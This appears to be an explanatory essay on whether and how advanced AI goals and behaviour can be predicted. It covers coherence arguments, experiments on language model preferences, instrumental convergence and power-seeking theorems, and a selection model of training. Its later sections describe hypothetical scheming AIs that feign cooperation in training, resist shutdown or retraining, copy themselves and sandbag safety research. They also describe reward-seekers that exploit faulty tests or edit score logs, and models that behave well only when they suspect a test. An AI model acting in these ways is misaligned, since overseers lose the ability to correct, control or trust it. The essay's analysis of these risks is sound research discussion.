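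Bounded optimality is a standard of rationality for an agent's program rather than its individual choices. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine has higher expected utility in the environment where it will work. It may still choose badly in some cases, because any program that did better in those cases would do worse in others.

Resource-rational models score a decision by the value of its result minus a penalty for the time and computing power used to reach it. Say a quick rule finds a plan worth 8 with a penalty of 0.1, while a long search finds a plan worth 8.5 with a penalty of 2. The quick rule scores higher, by 7.9 to 6.5. If the plans were worth a hundred times as much and the penalties stayed the same, the search would score higher, by 848 to 799.9. The same agent would therefore choose more carefully when the stakes were higher.

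A predictor who knew the agent's goal could expect different things from each of these:

| Model of the agent | What she can expect | What she can't rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximiser | The best option every time, given what the agent believes | |
| Approximate maximiser | Good options in most cases, and few inconsistencies in simple ones | Freedom from every possible money pump |
| Bounded-optimal program | Good average results in the environment its designers had in mind | A good choice in any particular case, or good results somewhere new |
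| Resource-rational agent | Careful choices when the stakes are high and thinking is cheap | The same trade-offs in small decisions as in large ones |

If an option is obviously much better for the agent's goal, the agent will probably take it under any of these models. The system that valued blocking a shutdown at 8 and complying at 1, for example, would probably block it. If the values had been 8 and 7.9, only the exact maximiser's choice would be predictable. All of these predictions require knowing the agent's goal.

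### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Even a proof that advanced AI would maximise expected utility exactly would not by itself let us predict anything about its behaviour, because behaviour that looks irrational can still maximise some utility function. The agent that paid $3 to get its own apple back, for example, may have most wanted a banana on Monday, a carrot on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday. With that utility function, it got what it wanted every day and broke no axiom.

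Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. As Harris points out, we can't use such a function to learn what the agent will choose before it has chosen.

The problem also affects the other two claims. The money pump causes a loss only if we assume that an apple is worth the same on Wednesday as on Monday. If any utility function is allowed, no agent is exploitable, and the claim that agents avoid exploitation is trivially true. If strange utility functions are ruled out, the argument already assumes something about what the agent wants. Either way, the argument can't derive predictions from consistency alone.

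Bales suggests two possible sources of constraints on the agent's utility function. If developers build advanced AI with descendants of today's methods, studies of today's systems may show what sort of utility function to expect. There may also be general reasons to expect simple functions, perhaps because they need less computation. He adds in footnotes that the agent's probabilities need constraining too, since strange beliefs can account for strange behaviour just as strange desires can.

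### Measuring the preferences of language models

Experimenters deal with the triviality problem by fixing the list of outcomes in advance. A model that prefers the kayak to the horse, the horse to the $10 and the $10 to the kayak then counts as inconsistent, because experimenters can't explain its choices by adding details to the outcomes afterwards, such as the day of the week.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, required an answer of A or B, and repeated the questions with the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ:

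P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It converts the gap between the two averages, relative to the noise, into a probability. If the gap is zero, the model should choose each option half the time.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. If a model had chosen at random within each pair, a quarter of all triples would have formed a cycle, but for the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

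This is evidence that consistency can increase with scale, but a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from the gaps Thornley has in mind. When some models had no clear preference, they always answered A, or always B, whatever the options were. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders and count this as indifference, which improves the fit. To tell indifference from a gap, the experimenters would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answer changed.

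*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) doubts that the remaining inconsistencies are random noise around one ranking. The researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. Under the rule they tested, a model that picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 90% of the time. The models broke this rule far more than noise would explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

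The two results conflict less than they seem to. A model that picked A over C only 60% of the time would break the 90% rule without producing a cycle. In Mazeika and colleagues' formula, some outcomes can also be noisier than others, which can break the rule even with a single ranking, though it can't explain a strong cycle like the one with the athlete. The largest model Chawla and colleagues tested also had 35 billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest open model in the earlier experiment.

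Chawla and colleagues think that a model may contain several internally consistent rankings and use different ones for different answers. Their estimates for the car dilemmas range from one effective ranking for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. These rankings may not be rival sets of values, because some models also needed several rankings for plain facts, where values presumably play no part. OLMo 3 7B had nearly five for the populations of American cities.

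Other experiments find that models' rankings of options are steadier than the strength of their preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models reliably turned down investments that were worse in both respects. But changing an option's place on the list, or adding a third option that nobody should want, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. An expected utility maximiser needs more than a ranking, because whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

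In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when language models estimated how much a person would pay for things. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates did not add up in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. Because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, the results bear more on how consistently they estimate value than on what they themselves prefer.

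*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all four axioms and found that they complied more often when they could reason before answering. One small model, Qwen3-4B, followed expected monetary value closely when it chose between a sure sum and a gamble. When the experimenters told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Measuring its attitude to risk under the first prompt would therefore not have predicted its choices under the second.

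### From stated preferences to behaviour

These findings would matter more if the preferences guided what the models did. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether they did. They first repeated the utility measurements on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised in the prompt that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

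Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of doing better, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the models to make an effort. The work got worse when the prize would go to a harmful cause.

The result weakens the inference from a neat utility function to a goal that an AI will pursue. But it covers only four kinds of short writing task, so it doesn't show that preferences never affect behaviour. An agent with more freedom might choose which tasks to do, and its preferences could affect that choice. The museum-fire questions don't show that preferences affect behaviour, because naming a painting to save is only a stated choice.

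### Erratic and systematic errors

An agent could have perfectly steady goals and still act erratically because it is bad at carrying out its plans. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether AI systems go wrong in the same way each time. They usually ran each question or task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that typical answer. A model that always picked the same wrong answer, or consistently pursued the wrong goal, would have bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share of error that comes from variance.

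Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time it was asked about being disconnected. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the data for the hardest questions were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

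However, error-incoherence is variance's share of the error, so it doesn't show how much error there is. If an old model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a new one has a bias² of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04, error-incoherence rises from 25% to 80%, even though the new model is much more accurate and its answers vary less. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post, makes this objection using a model with tiny amounts of bias and variance, and questions whether its high "incoherence" should reassure anyone.

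Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a model would be safer, because when it pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would vary from one run to the next. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to control how it divides into bias and variance. He accepted that parts of the blog post announcing the work had been sloppy. A later version of the paper gives its measure the narrower name "error-incoherence", though it still uses "incoherence" in many places.

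Hägele and colleagues found that models are more erratic when they reason for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more erratic, with similar accuracy. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

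Even if the finding holds up, it is mostly about competence. Most of the tasks had a right answer, and varied errors on such tasks don't show that a model lacks a consistent goal, just as a chess player can lose in a different way each time and still want to win. The models tested date from 2025, and newer agents can complete much longer software tasks, which would be difficult without catching many of their own mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If future agents get better at correcting random errors, a larger share of their remaining errors could be systematic.

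### The repaired argument

Bales reaches a weaker conclusion, that optimisation will probably bring AI closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise be, particularly in situations it meets often and those where someone might actually exploit it. How close it gets depends on how much effort consistency takes and what else that effort could achieve.

The experiments fit the weaker claim, that agents are pushed towards consistency in common situations, fairly well. Larger models and models that reason before answering are more consistent, and they do best on simple choices between clear options. They do worse when irrelevant details change, as might be expected if the push is limited to common situations. The results don't show that models will become perfectly consistent, but the weaker claim doesn't require that.

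Expected utility theory predicts what an agent will do only when combined with an assumption about its utility function, and the prediction may depend mostly on that assumption. In the shutdown example, the same formula led to resistance or compliance depending on whether the system had a preference against defying its operator. Bales therefore recommends using the theory alongside other models, including looser ideas of what it means to pursue a goal.

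## What can be predicted when the final goals are unknown

People who move to a new city want different things from it, but nearly all of them start by looking for somewhere to live. Similarly, one can predict that an advanced AI will take certain steps that would help with almost any goal, without knowing what its final goals are.

Bostrom bases predictions of this kind on two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so an agent with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, can still be highly intelligent. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

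According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

### From possible goals to probable ones

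Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis covers which combinations of intelligence and final goals are logically possible, and doesn't imply that any given combination would be easy to build. It also doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. Parents could in principle give a child almost any string of letters as a name, but they choose some names far more often than others.

"An AI could want anything" implies "we have no idea what it will want" only if nothing about how people build AI makes some goals more likely than others. Bostrom doesn't believe this, since he thinks competent designers might give an AI the goal they intended and a digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives. He also thinks an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values, which is a claim about probability and needs its own evidence.

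Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, objects that intelligence and goals are less independent than Bostrom supposes. Almost any interesting goal is too vague to program in advance. If an AI is supposed to make as many paperclips as possible, it needs to know whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long that couldn't hold any paper, or ordinary clips in a world with no paper left and nobody to use them. Programmers can't answer every such question beforehand, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

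It is puzzling how an agent could learn its final goal, because learning needs some standard of success. An agent can learn to mine ore by checking whether ore leads to more paperclips. But if it judges its final goal by some other standard, then meeting that standard was its actual final goal. Petersen proposes that the agent can look for the version of its goal that best fits everything else it believes and wants.

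He thinks this search for coherence would take the AI a long way towards ethics. Software can be copied and modified, so there is no sharp line between an AI's later self and a successor it builds. A coherent AI would therefore treat its goals as continuous with those of its successors and, for the same reason, with those of its designers, who presumably wanted paperclips that somebody could use. The designers' goals are mixed up with other people's, and an agent that tries to reconcile all of them is more or less reasoning ethically.

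Bostrom's general reply to arguments like this is that an agent can fall short of some richer standard of reason and still plan extremely well. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Petersen answers that such a man would plan badly. He would book a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on the anaesthetic, knowing that he would cancel in horror when the day came, and might have to hire thugs to drag him there. But this shows only that changing goals interfere with planning, and a desire for paperclips needn't change from day to day.

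The weakest step in Petersen's argument is from understanding the designers' goals to sharing them. People know that their sex drive evolved because it led their ancestors to have children, and they use contraception anyway. An AI could likewise work out exactly why its designers wanted paperclips and not care. Petersen also concedes that his argument does not cover simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, the AI might have nothing left to learn about its goal. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. If he is right, some goals are more likely than others in a highly intelligent agent, but Bostrom's claim about which goals are possible mostly still holds.

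### What is useful and what is worth pursuing

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis makes two claims, that things like technology and resources would be useful to have and that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with his projects, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much of his time and might not work. People sometimes answer that a superintelligence could get these things with few drawbacks. Gallow replies that whether something is a drawback depends on what the agent wants, so this answer already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

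Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. He gives himself as an example: he could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that many kinds of agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they generally like power.

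It is also unclear what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that no existing account of promotion, including those based on probability, supports the claim that gathering extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. One way to avoid this problem is to ask instead which act has the highest expected utility. This assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which a real agent may not do, but it allows exact answers.

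### Random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing. A "world" in his model is a way that everything could turn out, and the agent's desires give each world a number, which is higher the more the agent likes it. He then assigns probabilities to these numbers under three conditions:

- Equal means: we don't expect the agent to like any one world more than any other.
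- Symmetry: a world is as likely to beat the average by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Independence: learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the rest.

Under these conditions, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer any act A to any other act B as the reverse, because every possible set of desires has an equally likely mirror image. In the mirror image, each world that was above the average is the same distance below it, and vice versa. An agent with those desires would make the opposite choice.

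With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose the first act is certain to lead to one particular world, the second is equally likely to lead to either of two other worlds, and the third is equally likely to lead to any of four more. The first act is worth as much as its one world, which could be a lot or very little. The third is worth the average of its four worlds, so high and low values tend to cancel out. The first act is therefore the most likely of the three to be the best and also the most likely to be the worst.

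To put numbers on this, Gallow makes the stronger assumption that the value of every world follows the same normal distribution. The spread in an act's expected utility is then proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds that the act might lead to. That gives 1 for the certain act, 0.71 for the coin toss and 0.5 for the four-way draw, and the agent chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow gives the same three figures for an illustration of his own.

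An agent with random desires is therefore somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance. This gives little support to Bostrom's list. If anything, it makes the agent less likely to pursue better technology and greater intelligence, whose results are hard to foresee. The bias also may not make any particular act likely. Gallow compares it to people's fondness for round numbers. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

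He also proves that each of n available acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the agent's choice. An act has an even chance of beating each of its n − 1 rivals, and beating some of them makes it no less likely to beat the others, so its chance of beating them all is at least the chance of winning n − 1 coin tosses in a row. This lower bound is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, but only about 0.2% for ten.

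This last result assumes that different acts never lead to the same world, because the description of a world includes what the agent did. Gallow thinks this is realistic. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn humanity into computers, and a model shouldn't rule out that preference.

### Plans that share a first step

Real agents make many choices in a row. Gallow considers a "resolute" agent, which picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, and a "sophisticated" one, which predicts what it will choose later and picks its first step accordingly.

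Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one per day, and can take only one. Each day it can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. There are five plans, one for each prize, and if the value of each prize follows the same normal distribution, each plan is equally likely to be the best. Four of the plans begin with waiting, so a resolute agent waits on the first day with a probability of 80%. A sophisticated agent does the same, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other four.

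So random desires favour steps that lead to more choices, which is different from favouring survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives it faces the same choice again. Most of the available plans involve playing at least once, so a resolute agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to stop.

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader objected that most agents with random desires would gain power early and use it later. Gallow replied that there might be more plans of that kind, which would favour them, but that their results would also be harder to predict, which would count against them. He had no idea which effect would be larger, but he was sure that, given any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

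The reader answered that comparing plans two at a time doesn't show what the best plans have in common. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. An agent with random desires might be equally likely to prefer either, but nearly all of the *best* plans could still begin with improving technology.

The published paper partly answers the objection. Its prize game counts how many plans share a first step, as the reader wanted. But the paper doesn't cover the reader's other case, in which technology makes each later step more powerful without adding to the number of choices.

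A simple example suggests that the outcome in such a case depends on what sort of desires the agent has. Suppose it has ten turns to move a dial that starts at 0. On each turn it can move the dial one place left or right, or leave it alone. It can also spend the first turn on an upgrade that makes every later move ten places instead of one. Without the upgrade, it can finish on any of the 21 positions from −10 to 10. With the upgrade, it can finish on any of the 19 multiples of ten from −90 to 90.

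If the agent wants the dial as far to the right as possible, it will upgrade. If it wants the dial as close as possible to a random target between −90 and 90, upgrading is better for 150 of the 181 targets. But if it likes each position to a random degree, unrelated to how much it likes the neighbouring ones, it is nearly as likely to upgrade as not, because 18 of the 37 positions it can reach are possible only without the upgrade, 16 only with it, and three either way.

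The reader's objection therefore works if the agent tends to value similar outcomes similarly, as it would with most things people would call a goal. Gallow's independence condition excludes this. Under that condition, if you learn that an agent highly values a world with a billion paperclips, you learn nothing about how much it values a world with a billion and one. This may be a fair way to represent complete ignorance, but it means that an agent would want as many paperclips as possible only by an extraordinary coincidence.

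### Whether an agent would keep its goals

Gallow does find support for one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gets it the better of two worlds, whereas changing them gets it only one. If the values of all three worlds follow the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three. (They are three different worlds, because the agent may care whether its desires change as well as what it gets.)

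Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to reach its present goal if it still has that goal later. He recognises exceptions. An AI might give itself the final goal of honouring its agreements so that others would trust it enough to make deals, or it might delete a part of its utility function that took a lot of memory to store and was unlikely ever to matter.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Someone is instrumentally rational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Suppose that on Monday Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal that night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She declined cake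 only after she had given up the goal, so, the argument goes, she never failed to take the means to a goal she had.

A critic answered with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she'll lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. If she decides not to press it, she makes a mistake at that moment, because she ensures that the wall won't be finished while she still wants it finished.

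The disagreement is partly about how an agent judges the future. Suppose an AI makes ten paperclips a day for ten days, but can switch to baking cakes after the first day. If it judges the whole period by its present goal, carrying on is worth 100 paperclips and switching is worth 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, switching would be no worse than carrying on. But another critic pointed out that an agent that judged this way might do even better by giving itself a goal it couldn't fail to achieve.

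Southan replied that an agent could look ahead with its present goal in mind and still regard any failure after it drops that goal as irrelevant. He doesn't predict that AI will abandon its goals, and he accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. Southan, Ward and Semler argue only that an agent isn't instrumentally irrational just because it changes its goal. There may be other reasons to expect an AI to keep its goals, such as how people build it.

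The critics are right about expected utility maximisers, because these agents rank futures by their current utility functions. Ronya's case depends on a looser kind of goal, which she can pursue today without caring whether she'll still be pursuing it tomorrow. Bostrom's argument doesn't show which kind of goal an advanced AI would have, so anyone who predicts that an AI will resist retraining is assuming that its goals will be unlike Ronya's.

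### Power as a convergent goal

Several of the things on Bostrom's list look like forms of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks whether agents with random goals would seek power as such. He also starts from ignorance, but assumes less than Gallow about the agent's utility function. He assumes that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, but he doesn't assume independence.

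Tarsney treats an agent's power as the range of probabilities it could give to the various outcomes. In the clearest case, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent could do everything from the first that it could do from the second, and something more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the first position, since it can't lose and may gain. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and would accept at least a small risk to get there.

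Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that stays switched on can usually do nothing and get much the same result as being switched off. Free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore it. But as Tarsney admits, real choices almost always close off some possibilities while opening others, so these comparisons are idealised.

Tarsney finds a bias towards survival and Gallow doesn't, partly because they distinguish outcomes differently. In Gallow's model, staying on and doing nothing leads to a different world from being switched off, and the agent might love one and hate the other. Tarsney's argument works only if the two count as the same outcome. That seems right for an agent that cares only about paperclips, but not for one that also cares about how things come about.

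Many positions can't be ranked by power. In a version of Tarsney's example with ten possible outcomes, an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of the agent's choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost raises the probability of one outcome of its choice to 25% and splits the remaining 75% equally among the other nine. The table shows the chance that each agent gets an outcome it likes.

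| The agent | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent takes the veto if it is easy to please and the boost if it is hard to please. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't say which kind is more likely. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can solve this, because any complete ranking would sometimes mispredict one kind of agent or the other.

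The problem shrinks when an agent has a chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be useful to both agents in the table and to almost any other. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about an AI that could realistically take control of the world than about one that has rivals of similar strength.

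Whether an agent should try to seize power still depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. Suppose success would bring the agent its best outcome, with a utility of 1, failure would leave it with 0, and it expects 0.6 if it doesn't try. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 60%.

In Tarsney's sense of power, one agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with whatever the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also says he has given no reason to think that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

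### Counting reward functions

The best-known formal argument that AI will seek power is a 2021 theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad explains and criticises. The theorem applies to agents that move between a fixed number of states and collect a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two states, X and Y, and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states (shutdown, X and Y), and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, entering the room is better if the agent is patient enough to care mainly about where it ends up. The general theorem is roughly that if one action leads to the same sorts of future as another, or to more of them, then it is optimal for at least as many of the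 ways of shuffling the rewards. Shutdown leads to only one future, so avoiding it is optimal for most shufflings.

From this, Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. In the theorem, an agent has more power when it is better able to achieve its goals, which could include saving whales.

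Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep, and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains far more possible futures than the room does, so by the same theorem most shufflings of the rewards favour going there. If the number of possible futures predicts behaviour, engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the more natural reaction, which is that a sensible agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them about equally. But then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number too.

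Thorstad's last objection is that a shuffled reward function need not be one that the agent could easily have had. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes would make him prefer to rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, even more of the shufflings would make him prefer a crime, but that doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

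This seems to be the most serious of the three objections. The theorem is a correct result about counting, but it supports a prediction only if the shufflings are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues don't model how an agent comes to have its values, so they can't show this. Thorstad goes further and suggests that even imperfect training would teach a superintelligence that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. The theorem doesn't support this claim, and he offers little direct evidence for it.

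### Different lists of goals

The trouble with Dreamland affects any attempt to turn ignorance about goals into probabilities. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether an AI's goal will give it a reason to keep running indefinitely. She has no information, so she decides to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Her answer depends on how she lists them:

| How she divides up the possible goals | Chance of a reason to keep running |
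|---|---|
| Goals that never end; goals that the AI can finish | 50% |
| Make paperclips; count sand; calculate π; finish the current task | 75% |
| The same list, with "finish the current task" split into ten different tasks | 23% |

The forecaster knows equally little each time. She could list the possible outcomes instead, as the formal models do, but her probabilities would still depend on how she describes them. Suppose the act in Gallow's model that is certain to lead to one world produces a paperclip. If she also records whether the clip lands facing left or right, the act becomes a coin toss between two worlds. Its chance of being chosen falls from 38% to 35%, even though the act itself hasn't changed and she describes the other acts as before. Tarsney's rule about swapping utilities also depends on what counts as a single outcome.

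His simplest result is more robust. If an agent could bring about every outcome from one position that it could from another, plus others, it can't do worse by choosing the first, however finely we divide the outcomes the two positions share. Few real choices are like that. For the rest, a forecaster has to decide which list of goals to use, which requires some idea of which goals the system's developers are likely to produce.

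## Predicting goals from the way an agent will be trained

Someone who knows how developers will train an AI can judge some goals to be more likely than others. Most developers start with pretraining, in which an AI learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the AI attempts tasks, a program or a second AI (the grader) scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in the highest-scoring attempts more likely to recur. The behavioural selection model is a theory about which motives this process will produce.

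In this theory, training works like natural selection. An AI contains many patterns of thought, meaning computations that affect what it does, and training strengthens or weakens each one according to the behaviour it causes. If a cleaning robot has a pattern that makes it reach for any rubbish in front of it, and reaching for rubbish earns a high score, training strengthens that pattern.

Some of these patterns are motives. A motive to get X makes the AI favour actions it believes will lead to X. X can be as grand as world peace or as small as closing every bracket in a piece of code, so an AI can have motives in this sense without an overall plan. To estimate whether a motive will last, a forecaster works out what it would make the AI do during training and whether those actions would increase the motive's influence.

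She can often skip the details of what the AI would do. Take a coding AI whose score is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from another AI. If it wants there to be many paperclips in ten years and realises that training will change it unless it scores well, it will write the same code as an AI that cares only about its score.

In other cases, whether training strengthens a motive can depend on how capable the AI is. For example, an AI might want the score recorded in its log file to be as high as possible. If it can raise that score only by passing tests, training will strengthen the motive. But a more capable AI might find out how to edit the log file. It could then raise the recorded score without affecting the score that the training algorithm uses, and training would no longer strengthen the motive.

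### Motives that training could favour equally

In the simplest version of the theory, only the score determines how much influence a motive ends up with. Three very different kinds of AI could then get the highest possible score.

One is the reward-seeker, which aims for a high score from the process that trains it. A close relative, the influence-seeker, aims to keep its influence over how the AI behaves once people are using it. The two would usually act alike, but developers could tell them apart by offering a high score for something plainly harmful and then actually giving it. A reward-seeker would accept, even though the developers would then try to train the tendency out of it, while an influence-seeker would refuse so that it isn't detected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which develops the theory further, treats both as members of a larger family and gives the reward-seeker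 no special status. It also calls it "far from certain" that any member of the family will arise.

An AI with some other long-term goal, like the one that wants paperclips, could also score well. AI safety researchers call this a schemer, because it cooperates with training only to have influence later. They expect it to seek power once it is in use, since power would help with most long-term goals. It may not do quite as well in training as a reward-seeker, because it sometimes puts its own goal ahead of a high score, for example by copying itself to another computer or deliberately doing poor safety research. It could also mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught.

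Finally, an AI could have a mixture of narrow motives. The coding AI might like passing tests and pleasing the AI that rates it, and also have a hundred habits that matter only in particular situations. In the right proportions, these could earn it the highest possible score even though it has nothing resembling a single goal. Such an AI may struggle with unfamiliar work because none of its habits fit, whereas an AI that asks what the grader wants can work out how to approach a new kind of task. But developers may use only a few scoring methods, in which case a few narrow motives would be enough.

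An agent with a mixture of narrow motives would probably behave in use much as it did in training, though some mixtures could include a motive to take power when the chance arose. A reward-seeker would probably keep doing what scores well, but it is unclear what it would do when nobody was scoring it. A schemer's behaviour could change completely once it had enough power. The theory predicts that training will favour these three types of agent over many others, but how worrying the result is depends mostly on which of the three emerges.

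### Why the intended motive can lose

Developers would like a coding AI that wants to do what they intend. If a test used to grade the AI in training contains a mistake, that AI will write the correct program and fail the test, while an AI that seeks reward will write the wrong program to pass it. The intended motive is at a disadvantage whenever the grader rewards something the developers didn't want, and graders are likely to make more mistakes as the work becomes harder to check.

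Even a small disadvantage can matter if training lasts long enough. In a crude example with invented numbers, an AI starts by acting on the intended motive 99% of the time and seeking reward 1% of the time. The intended motive scores 0.95 and reward-seeking scores 1. Each round of training multiplies each motive's share by its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | Share of reward-seeking |
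|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 99.7% |

If the developers stop after 50 rounds, the intended motive still mostly governs what the AI does. If the AI never tries seeking reward, that motive's share starts at zero and stays there. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about real training, where the things an AI happens to try determine which motives the grader evaluates. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which an AI's tendencies before reinforcement learning affect what it learns during that training. Many current AIs probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have raised their scores.

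Developers can reduce the disadvantage of following instructions by correcting the tests or changing their instructions. In a method called inoculation prompting, they tell the AI during training that it may exploit faulty tests. The AI can then get the high score without disobeying its instructions, so training no longer discourages it from following them.

Companies also test an AI before they release it, and may retrain it if they don't like what they find. These tests can expose a reward-seeker, which would do harm if the developers offered a high score for it. An AI that wants to be released is harder to expose, because it has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Repeated testing could therefore favour AIs with good motives or AIs that are good at hiding bad ones, depending on how well the tests distinguish them.

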